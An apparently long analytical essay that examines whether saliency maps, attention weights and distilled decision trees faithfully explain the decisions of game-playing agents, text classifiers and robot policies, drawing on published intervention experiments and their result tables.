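In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using it as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and made it fall. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier. Yet the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. (They call all but one of these correlations insignificant, but by the p-values they list, three of the four are significant. All four are weak in any case.)

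This result is less damaging to saliency maps than Atrey and colleagues suggest. The map indicated that the score mattered to the agent, and changing the score did affect its play. But the brightness of the score on the map did not show how much the agent's performance depended on it.

The last case began with the impression that enemies in Amidar were brighter when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance, which already cast doubt on the idea. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away also had almost no effect on their brightness. Observation alone can sometimes refute a claim, but confirming one without an intervention is much harder.

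Atrey and colleagues say that the blur-based maps showed no correlation either, but their figures show a weak one in ordinary play, where all five enemies were slightly brighter when they were closer (correlations between −0.19 and −0.32). When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no common direction. A viewer could therefore have noticed a real pattern in the recordings but misjudged its cause.

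Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot explain behaviour without further evidence. That seems fair, although their experiments covered only two games and agents without memory, and did not include attention maps. They also warn that repeated interventions would work poorly on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier changes. Mott and colleagues and Greydanus and colleagues both used recurrent agents. The case studies therefore show how easily inferences from saliency maps can fail, but they don't refute the specific claims made about those agents.

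### Attention weights in text classifiers

Attention weights avoid one of these problems, since obtaining them doesn't require blurring anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether they are faithful explanations of language models. In their main model, an LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for every word. The model averages these vectors using softmax attention weights, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Mott and colleagues' agent has much the same structure, with cells of the screen in place of words.

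They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. The comparison uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs, where chance would give 50%. As a contrast, they tested a simple feedforward encoder that processes each word separately. The agreement between attention and gradients was:

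| Task | Recurrent encoder | Feedforward encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

(Where a task has two figures, they are for the two classes.)

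The difference between the encoders suggests that the problem comes from recurrence. In a recurrent encoder, the vector at one position can contain information from the whole text, so a high weight on the position of "waste" isn't necessarily a high weight on the word "waste". Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, add that training for classification doesn't require the network to preserve each word in its vector. They propose training methods that keep the vectors closer to the words. The same objection applies to Mott and colleagues' agent, since its cells also hold information from elsewhere on the screen.

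Jain and Wallace then asked whether different attention would have produced a different prediction. They kept the trained network's vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. The predictions often barely changed, even when the original attention had been concentrated on a few words. In one negative film review, the typical change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Next they searched for *adversarial* attention, meaning weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01. For the same review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the adversarial one highlighted "was", but both gave the same confident negative prediction.

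Different attention weights can produce the same verdict. Suppose three words have vectors that contribute 2, 2 and −1 to the verdict before weighting. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 1.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Someone looking at the weights would credit the first word in one case and the second in the other.

There were exceptions, such as when the network identified a patient as diabetic. Moving the attention then did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record were very strong evidence. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, that many irrelevant words may lower τ, and that the attention mechanism might never produce the adversarial weights by itself. They think *hard* attention may be more transparent, since the selected words are then responsible for the output by construction. This argument favours the ten-patch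 agent of Tang and colleagues over designs with softer attention, though hard attention doesn't show which of the ten patches mattered.

### What survives the reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but reject the argument from adversarial attention. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained model would attend this way. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result, since an average film review has 179 words and the model predicts only one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

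They propose four tests. The simplest replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two sets of news texts this barely lowered performance, so the network didn't need attention there and those tasks can't be used to settle the dispute. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Another test trains eight copies of a model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied considerably for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial results there less impressive.

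The third test gives the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.75 with the learned weights and 0.40 with equal weights. The learned weights were also better than equal ones on the other three tasks, so they aren't arbitrary.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. This is a fairer version of the adversarial search because one set of parameters has to work for every text. The models' attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested, but it still differed considerably. On all four tasks, they found models that predicted about as well as the originals and whose attention differed by at least 0.4 on average,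 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. With more extreme adversarial weights, the simpler network predicted poorly on three tasks, scoring only 0.50 for diabetes, but for anaemia it did as well as with the original weights.

Much of the criticism therefore still holds. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the results should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. Their third test shows that the attention weights contain useful information about words, but not that the original model made a given prediction because of the highlighted words. Tutek and Šnajder also doubt that the results from the trained adversaries show much. Training an adversary to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, may push it towards similar attention, and a very different attention map might be another good explanation.

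Neither side had tested whether the highly weighted parts of an input support the model's prediction or count against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) later did so by removing the most highly weighted part and checking whether the model became less confident. Sometimes it became more confident, which means that part was evidence against the prediction. Raw attention was among the worst of nine explanation methods on this test. For a game agent, a highlighted ghost could be a reason for moving left or a reason against it.

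Attention can also be nearly the same when behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models that were told to avoid a particular word. In the hardest cases, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal, which shows where information can flow but not how the model uses it.

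### What a faithfulness test must satisfy

If only interventions can test an explanation, the next problem is which interventions count. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition with two conditions. It applies to an *attribution*, a set of scores for how much each input or concept contributed to an output. The first condition is *agreement*:

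|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

Δℓ is the change in the output's logit after rerunning the model with the intervention. Δℓ̂ is the change that the scores predict without rerunning it, and ξ is the permitted error. The second condition, *validity*, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs.

Suppose an explanation of a Pong agent attributes 1.4 of the logit for "up" to the ball and none to the displayed score. With ξ = 0.2, the explanation passes if removing the ball lowers the logit by 1.3, but fails if removing the score lowers it by 0.6.

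An attention map can't be tested this way until someone chooses a rule that turns its weights into predictions. A weight of 0.8 on the ball's cell doesn't show how far the logit would move without the ball, or in which direction. If the predictions fail, the rule may be at fault rather than the map. A blur-based map already contains the measured effect of each blur, so checking it against those blurs doesn't test it. It has to predict something else, such as the effect of moving an enemy.

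The validity condition addresses the problem of unnatural inputs. Covering part of a picture with a grey square removes information but also adds edges and a colour, and Greydanus and colleagues note that this might increase a classifier's confidence that the picture shows an elephant. They chose blurring to add as little as possible, but a Pong network isn't trained on blurred balls either. A change in its output may be due to the missing information or to the unfamiliar frame. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of removing an input, which makes the results less dependent on any one method, but the inputs are still unfamiliar.

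Madsen and colleagues instead hide random words throughout training, so that the model learns to handle missing words. A developer could do the same for an agent by blanking out random patches of the screen. That would help with new agents but not with existing ones, since an agent retrained this way may have a different policy.

Changing the game state, as Atrey and colleagues did, produces frames that the game could display but that may be unfamiliar to the agent. If the Breakout agent rarely saw a tunnel on the right during training, moving one there may fail the validity condition. The fake lane that Tang and colleagues drew for their driving agent may fail it too. Such tests are still worth running because they show what the agent does in new situations, but a failure doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong about familiar ones.

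The definition was made for language models, and Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which designed its own model to meet it. It is easiest to apply to a single decision, with the logit of an action in place of the logit of a word. Whole games are harder to compare because once an intervention changes one action, the next frame also changes, and within a few seconds the agent may be in a part of the game that the explanation didn't cover. A lower return shows that the intervention mattered somewhere in the game, but testing an explanation of a particular action requires returning to the same state and comparing the agent's next choice with and without the intervention.

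## Do attention maps show what drives the action?

Mott and colleagues wanted to show that attention influences their agent's actions rather than just accompanying them. They added an object to the screen, blurred small parts of the image and deleted small attention weights. Sceptics ask for interventions like these, and the results mostly favour the attention maps. But the results support a narrower claim than a viewer of the maps is likely to make.

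### An extra fish in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish and other enemies. Mott and colleagues added a fish to the frames the agent received but not to the game itself, so no shot could destroy it. The fish came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happened in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish remained, and the agent turned back and fired again.

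A memorised series of moves can't explain this, because the agent never needed a shot at that place and time during training. The second shot is especially good evidence, since the agent had a reason to fire it only because the first had failed.

The test shows that the agent reacts to fish and attends to them when it does. However, any competent agent should shoot at a fish in an unusual place, with or without an attention mechanism, and the paper doesn't report the same test on the two baselines. A more informative test would use a case where the attention map implies behavior that we wouldn't expect from common sense. For example, if all four heads ignored a fish, we would expect from the map that the agent wouldn't shoot it. The paper also shows only one sequence and doesn't give the number of attempts. It includes no comparable test of the path scanning or the trip wires, which are among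 the claims that Atrey and colleagues listed as unsupported by experiments.

### Agreement with blur-based maps

For the second test, Mott and colleagues let the agent play more than 200 normal frames of Ms Pacman. They then fed it the last frame again and again, each time with a blur at a different point, and measured the change in the action probabilities and in the value estimate V(s). (Greydanus and colleagues had used the logits instead.)

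Blurring the area around the player changed the policy most, and this area matched one of the attention heads. The value estimate changed most when areas further along the corridors were blurred, which matched the head that attends to the paths ahead. This agreement is some evidence that the attention maps show what affects the network's output, because the two methods work differently. One displays weights inside the network, and the other changes the image and measures the output. But the maps were compared by eye, without measuring how closely they agree over many frames. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) points out that perturbation-based maps depend on the parameters a researcher chooses. A wider blur, for instance, would produce a more spread-out map, which might fit a different head.

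The result also makes it less clear that the agent plans ahead. The scanning head produces the most striking pattern in the maps, but it seems to affect mainly V(s), which helps to train the policy and plays no part in picking actions. If so, the agent may be using the corridors to predict its return while choosing its next move from what is close to the player. However, Mott and colleagues report that the policy is sensitive to points along the path the agent is about to take, so the scanning probably has some effect on its moves.

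### Deleting the small weights

The third test asks whether the agent relies on the dark parts of the map. Mott and colleagues set a weight to zero if it was below a fraction t of the largest weight in the same map, then rescaled the rest to add up to 1:

kept(i) = weight(i) if weight(i) ≥ t × largest weight, otherwise 0

new weight(i) = kept(i) / Σ kept(j), summed over all cells j

In the earlier four-cell example, the weights were 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. With t = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.081, which keeps the ball and the paddle and removes the two empty cells. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum, 0.92, gives about 0.88 and 0.12. The answer changes from (3.46, 0.92, 0.15) to (3.76, 1.00, 0.12), which is a little closer to the ball's own values, so an agent that needs information about the ball loses nothing.

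They ran trained agents on four games, 15 times with the cut-off and 15 times without:

| Game | Score with t = 0.1, relative to the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They conclude that performance does not degrade for values of t up to 0.1. None of the four games shows a clear loss, but the uncertainties are large. The average, weighted by precision, is about 93% ± 7%, which is consistent with both no loss and a loss of a tenth or more.

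How much the test proves depends on how evenly a head spreads its attention. If all 540 cells had the same weight, the cut-off would remove nothing, because every weight would equal the largest one. If one cell had a weight of 0.2 and the other 539 shared the remaining 0.8 evenly, each of them would have about 0.0015, and the cut-off would remove four fifths of the total weight. An unchanged score would then be strong evidence that the dark cells don't matter. Mott and colleagues don't report how much weight the cut-off removed in each game.

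### Dark cells and dark pixels

Even a perfect result on this test would apply only to grid cells, but viewers take the map to show which parts of the screen matter. The two differ because a cell can hold information from outside its own part of the image.

The published kernel sizes and strides determine how far this can go. Each output of the first convolutional layer covers 8 pixels in each direction, and neighbouring outputs lie 4 pixels apart. The second layer combines 4 by 4 of these outputs, so it covers 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels, and its own outputs lie 4 × 2 = 8 pixels apart. The convolutional LSTM combines 3 by 3 of those:

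current frame: 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels

It also combines 3 by 3 cells of its own memory from the previous step. Each step back in time therefore adds another 2 × 8 = 16 pixels:

n frames earlier: 36 + 16n pixels

A bright cell can contain information about a ghost up to 18 pixels from its centre in the current frame, and up to 26 pixels away in the frame before. With eight earlier frames, the field of a cell in the middle of the screen grows to 36 + 16 × 8 = 164 pixels wide, more than the screen's full width of 160. The agent repeats each action four times and doesn't see the frames in between, so eight of its frames cover about half a second of play.

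This is an inference from the architecture about what the cells can carry, and nobody has shown that the trained agents use them this way. There is also reason to expect that the agents keep most information local. The position code attached to a value describes the cell's own position, so an agent that stored the ball's speed in a distant cell would receive it with the wrong location. In the Ms Pacman test, blurring far from the bright regions made little difference, but the blur affected only the last of more than 200 frames, so information that had already spread through the memory was still available.

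A more direct test would blank out the pixels far from any bright cell for a second or two and compare the agent's actions with those of an undisturbed copy. Deleting dark cells doesn't remove all the information from those pixels, because the remaining cells keep any information already drawn from the surrounding screen.

The policy LSTM also has its own memory, and it receives the queries, the last action and the last reward along with the answers. An agent could therefore work out where the ball will land, wait, and move the paddle several steps later. By then its attention may be on something else, and the map at that moment would show the wrong cause. The fish test rules out an agent that acts from memory alone, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary move comes from the current frame. Measuring that would require keeping the LSTM's memory fixed and changing only the answers.

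### Inverting the map

The cut-off removes what the map marks as unimportant, whereas Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suppressed what their maps mark as important. Their agent multiplies the features at each location by a mask value M between 0 and 1. It has separate masks for the policy and the value estimate, so a viewer can tell which of the two a bright region serves. The maps of Mott and colleagues leave this ambiguous.

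After training, they replaced the policy mask M with 1 − M, so that bright regions became dark and dark ones bright. The average scores over 100 episodes were:

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
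| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |

The drop to near-random play shows that the policy needs a mask close to the one it learned with, but it doesn't measure how much the bright regions matter. Itaya and colleagues take it as evidence that the masks show regions useful for earning a high score, but inverting a mask can also change the overall strength of the features. For example, a mask of 0.9 everywhere would single out no region, yet inverting it would shrink every feature to a ninth of its usual size, and a network that had never been trained on such weak signals might well fail. A better control would keep the same mask values and shuffle their positions.

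*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made a similar comparison with masks derived from human play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent without a mask scores 1, agents averaged 1.10 with the best masks and 0.68 with those masks inverted. So an inverted mask doesn't always ruin an agent's performance, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Masks derived from human play can't show which regions an agent would have used on its own.

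Itaya and colleagues repeated the fish test in Seaquest, with the same result, and also ran a test with the oxygen gauge. The submarine has to surface when its oxygen runs low, and the policy mask highlights the gauge then. Shortly before the submarine refilled its oxygen, they pasted a full gauge into the image. The policy mask immediately stopped highlighting the gauge. The submarine kept rising for the next two frames they show, then dived.

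If the full gauge made the submarine turn back, this is strong evidence that the gauge controls surfacing. But a submarine also dives after refilling at the surface, and according to the paper, this one "rose to sea level" first. The dive may therefore have had nothing to do with the pasted gauge. Running the game from the same frame without the change would have shown whether the gauge caused the dive.

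### What ten patches guarantee

The patch agent of Tang and colleagues avoids some of these problems because its LSTM receives only 20 coordinates from the screen, two for each of ten patches. The attention module has no memory, so information can't spread from cell to cell over time. Unlike a soft attention map, this design guarantees that if two frames produce the same ten positions in the same order, and the LSTM is in the same state, the action is the same no matter what the rest of the screen contains.

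An attention map shows which patches the action is based on, but not what determined their selection. All 529 patches vote, including the 519 that the display leaves dark. In the three-patch example, the grass contributed 0.70 of a vote to the corner marker and 0.20 to the road's edge, and the marker won by 1.60 to 0.85. If repainting the grass swapped these two votes, the edge would win by 1.35 (0.70 + 0.25 + 0.40) to 1.10 (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.40), and the LSTM would receive the edge's position instead of the marker's. The grass would have changed the LSTM's input even though the display never highlights it and the edge and marker stayed the same.

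The controller therefore receives only the ten patches, but other parts of the screen can also affect the action. The earlier tests on modified tracks suggest that these other parts rarely matter on familiar-looking frames, but a larger change to the background can matter a great deal.

### Driving by the noise

Tang and colleagues replaced the grass in CarRacing with random noise. An agent trained on the normal game selected only patches of noise and scored −58, which means that it covered hardly any of the track. They then evolved new agents with the noisy background from the start, and varied the number of patches the agent could select:

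| Training background | Patches selected | Score on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10 | −58 ± 12 |
| Noise | 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| Noise | 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| Noise | 20 | 660 ± 259 |

The new agents also selected only noise. A car that drives for all 1,000 steps loses 100 points, so these scores mean the agents covered about 55%, 68% and 76% of the track's tiles. The track is different in every episode, so the agents can't have memorised a route, and their steering must have depended on where the road was.

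The road affects these agents' actions at every step, even though it never appears among the selected patches. A viewer who took the display at face value would wrongly conclude that the road didn't matter. Noise fills everything except the road, so the positions of the noisy patches indicate where the road is not, and the LSTM can steer for the gap. Tang and colleagues call this behaviour a "noise-avoiding policy". If the road bends left, noise appears in new places, the selected positions change and the car turns.

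This explanation also fits the rise in the scores, because 20 points outline a gap better than 5 do. But there is only one score for each number of patches, and evolution can produce better or worse agents by chance, so the trend is uncertain. Hiding the road under noise without changing the track itself would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the score should fall to about the level of a car that drives blind.

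The first two agents that select ten patches show even more clearly that an attention display can leave out what drives the action. Both displays show only patches of noise, but one agent hardly moves along the track and the other covers most of it. Both displays are accurate, but the agents differ in how the LSTM uses the positions, which the displays don't show.

Mott and colleagues argued that attention maps can reveal when an agent acts on the absence of an object, because the map may be bright over an empty spot. With the noisy background, however, the map is dark where the absence is informative. A soft-attention agent could also rely on areas that its map leaves dark, for example by attending to the walls of a maze to find the corridors.

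### Attention during training

Most of this evidence comes from fully trained agents and a few frames. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead followed agents through training and measured how much each object mattered at every stage. They call this attention, but their agents have no attention mechanism. They calculated it from saliency maps, mainly using *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

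They first find the units in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output, then trace each one back to the image and add up the relevance of all the pixels that belong to an object:

h(object) = Σ R(k) × R(object, k), summed over the selected units k and averaged over 50 frames

R(k) is unit k's share of the output, and R(object, k) is the object's share of unit k. Suppose two units have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball accounts for half of the first and a quarter of the second. The ball's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. Because the 50 frames stay the same throughout training, any change in the score must come from the network.

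Researchers compared four learning algorithms in Breakout, with ten agents each. All the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, before their results improved much. Agents trained with DQN and a related method, QR-DQN, later returned to the bricks, which reached about 60% of their total attention. The bricks' share stayed at about 20% for agents trained with PPO and another policy-gradient method, A2C.

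Beylier and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from this difference. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost their entire score, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so it is unlikely that the DQN agents were simply sensitive to any change. The profile had pointed to a weakness that didn't show up in normal scores. This experiment is among the best evidence that a measure of this kind can predict behaviour, but it compares only four algorithms, which differ in more than their attention to bricks.

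Their other two experiments are weaker as causal tests. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents preferred to play the ball with the higher attention score, even after the balls exchanged colours. But the reward design had shaped both the attention and the preference, so the attention may not have caused the preference. In a simulated button-pressing task, agents paid more attention to the buttons if the buttons moved around during training. Beylier and colleagues suggest that agents trained with fixed buttons had relied on sensing the arm's position. Testing those same agents with moving buttons would have checked this. The comparison instead used new agents that had barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average where the original agents scored 76.4.

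*Reward-Conditioned Attention* compares two agents that drove about equally well. One was rewarded for following the planned route and gave the route 33.5% of its attention. The other had the same rewards plus penalties for near-collisions, speeding and uncomfortable driving, and it gave the route only 16.4%. The paper takes the drop as a sign that reward content determines what an agent attends to. But attention weights always add up to 1, so more attention to other vehicles leaves less for the route, even if the agent relies on the route just as much. Moving the route and checking which agent follows it would separate the two possibilities, but the paper doesn't try this.

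### Cutting attention in robot policies

The most thorough recent tests are of *vision-language-action* models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models mostly learn by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but they have the same kind of attention weights, and it is also tempting to infer from those weights what drives the action.

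Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked particular attention connections and counted how often the robot still completed its task. They studied two models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on four sets of simulated tasks:

| Model and condition | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, normal | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5, actions can't attend to the image | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
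| OpenVLA, normal | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA, actions can't attend to the image | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

On the Spatial tasks, OpenVLA kept more than half of its success rate without any direct attention from the actions to the image. It could still use the text, which comes after the image and has already absorbed some visual information. When Shi and colleagues also blocked the exchange between image and text, the success rate fell to zero. A heatmap of the actions' attention to the image therefore leaves out the visual information that reaches the action through the text.

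OpenVLA's heatmaps also look more sensible. On the long tasks, its most attended patch lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5. But on three of the four sets of tasks, OpenVLA depended less than π0.5 did on the connection its heatmap shows. On the long tasks, both models failed without that connection. Someone who judged the two models by how sensible their heatmaps look would probably trust the wrong one.

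Shi and colleagues also covered parts of the image, which the tests on Atari agents did not do. Painting the background over the target object lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 76 points and OpenVLA's by 48. Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's rate more, by 69 points. Covering the background also reduced success, although about 60% of the attention was on the robot and the objects. The bright regions clearly matter in these models, and so does some of what lies outside them. Shi and colleagues caution that such tests show only which connections a model needs under a particular intervention, and that failing such a test isn't the same as failing in an unfamiliar room.

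*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) shows that a robot's action can go wrong even when the attention map is right. When the experimenters moved an object away from its place in training, the attention from the object's name in the instruction followed it. The paper argues that shortcuts from the instruction to the action override what the model sees. To separate this direct route from the one through the image, the experimenters blocked either the attention from the actions to the instruction or the attention through which the image representation takes in the instruction. They also checked that the blocking worked, which few studies of attention do as carefully. When the direct route was open, replacing the stored instruction that the actions attend to changed the robot's movements in every episode, but the same replacement left them unchanged when the route was blocked.

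A policy's actions can also change while its attention maps stay nearly the same. *STAR* (2026) steers a robot policy while it runs by modifying its hidden states, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. On the same input, the attention maps with and without the modification looked alike in the three late layers shown, and the share of attention on the object the robot was handling barely changed. The modification acts on the content that attention carries, which the maps don't show because they record only the weights.

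## Does a distilled tree explain the network or replace it?

Unlike an attention map, a tree program contains every step from its inputs to the action. But what a reader can learn from a distilled tree depends on whether the tree is the policy itself or only a *surrogate*, a readable approximation of a teacher network that still chooses the actions.

The same code can explain the network or replace it. In the Pong program that averaged 15.5 points, one branch returns LEFT when the paddle is far above the ball and the ball isn't close to the opponent. Someone who reads that branch knows the agent will do this if the program is playing, but can only predict it if the network is playing.

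### Rudin's argument and the reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions, instead of building interpretable models, is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. It adds that this rule would probably keep black boxes out of such decisions almost entirely.

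A surrogate tree is an inaccurate explanation of its teacher network in any state where the two choose different actions. If they agreed in every state, the developer could run the tree and discard the network.

The usual argument for keeping the network is that it performs better, and in some cases it clearly does. Kohler and colleagues found no tree program that matched the network on Tennis or Walker2d. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) used VIPER to distill PPO networks into trees with a depth of at most six. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key to open a door, the network scored 0.97 and the tree 0.55. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land softly, the network scored 283 and the tree 164.

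This is a good reason to keep the network, but it doesn't make the tree a good explanation. Two policies that earn different returns in the same game must act differently somewhere, so a tree that plays much worse than the network misdescribes at least some of the decisions that make the network better. Those are probably the decisions a user most wants to understand.

Rudin's rule requires showing that no readable policy would do as well, and a failed distillation doesn't show that either. Hu and colleagues trained a DoorKey program without a teacher, and it scored 0.95. Their LunarLander program scored 260, and whether that is "similar" to 283 depends on what the 23-point difference means in practice.

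A more modest case for surrogates is that they can help with troubleshooting. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for this purpose. An engineer looking for a fault can test the tree's explanation on the network itself, so a wrong explanation wastes some time. A patient or a defendant usually can't run such a test.

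### Equal returns and unequal actions

Researchers often judge a distilled tree by its return, which is reasonable if the tree will play the game in the network's place but doesn't show that the tree acts like the network. Suppose the ball in Pong takes 40 steps to travel to the opponent and back, and only the last ten matter. One policy leaves the paddle where it is until those last ten steps, and another moves it back to the centre. The two policies may agree on only a quarter of the steps and still win the same points.

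High fidelity can be just as misleading, because an average over all states can hide errors in the few states that decide the outcome. Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which a single wrong action loses the whole reward.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, measured both return and fidelity. They trained networks with DQN, PPO and A2C on two Atari games and LunarLander, and recorded the actions the networks chose over 1,000 episodes. They then fitted several simple models to each record. One was a decision tree. Another was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the largest. The returns, as a percentage of the network's, were:

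| Game and network | Tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% |
| Ms Pacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |

For the DQN network in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the network's return. Logistic regression agreed less often, in only 73.0% of states, yet earned almost twice the network's return. Neither explains the network very well, since each disagrees with it in more than a fifth of states.

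Small disagreements also add up. If its errors were spread at random, a tree that agrees with the network on 78% of steps would match it for ten steps in a row only about 8% of the time (0.78¹⁰). Qian and colleagues used behavioural cloning instead of DAgger, so the trees were trained without examples of how to recover from their own errors.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That order suits a policy that will replace the network, but a surrogate should be judged first on fidelity, because a model that doubles the network's return cannot be describing what the network does. They also say that training on all the states the network visits makes the surrogate reflect "the agent's actual behavior", but a model trained on the network's actions won't necessarily reproduce them.

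Even perfect fidelity may mean very little. In both Atari games, the A2C network chose the same action in every recorded state, so the distilled tree was a single leaf. In Ms Pacman, the leaf returned action 8 for all 173,506 states. The tree agrees with the network on all of them, but that agreement is not evidence that the network would choose action 8 in a state it had not visited. Qian and colleagues rightly treat both cases as uninformative.

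### Thresholds on features without names

The trees in *ReShap* also differ in what their tests are about. For Atari, a convolutional network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, F₁ to F₁₆, and the tree tests those. One path through the tree for the PPO network in Ms Pacman is:

```
F13 = 6.81,  is it <= 0.81?    no
F7  = 0.00,  is it <= 1.97?    yes
F11 = 11.71, is it <= 20.08?   yes
return action 7
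```

A reader can easily follow these steps but can't tell whether they concern a ghost, a pellet or a wall. Qian and colleagues had a language model describe the path. It wrote that the agent chose action 7 because F₁₃ was above its threshold while F₇ and F₁₁ were below theirs, which only restates the threshold comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning.

In LunarLander the inputs are physical quantities, so a path of the same length is much more informative. The tree first checks that the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, then that the craft is hardly rotating anticlockwise, then that the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. It then fires the main engine, which slows the craft's fall.

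Qian and colleagues also pruned the printed trees to three levels to make them legible, but measured fidelity and return on the full trees. The printed trees simplify trees that already approximate the network, so neither reported figure applies to them.

### When two features move together

A tree with named features, high fidelity and the same return as its teacher may still test different features from the ones the teacher uses. Kohler and colleagues note that in Pong the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9% correlated, because the opponent follows the ball. One of the six conditions in their Pong program tests the opponent's height.

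CART chooses whichever test best separates the teacher's actions in the recorded data, so it can choose a test on the opponent even if the network uses only the ball. Because a small tree can't reproduce everything the network does, every possible test leaves some states on the wrong side. If the best test on the ball misplaces 31 states out of 1,000 and the best test on the opponent misplaces 30, CART will generally choose the test on the opponent. The numbers might be reversed in another recording, so the tree's choice reflects a tiny difference between samples rather than which object the network responds to.

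Checking whether a distilled tree tests the opponent's height doesn't prove whether the network uses that height. If the tree itself plays the game, this uncertainty disappears, because we can see which branches read the opponent's height, whatever the network did.

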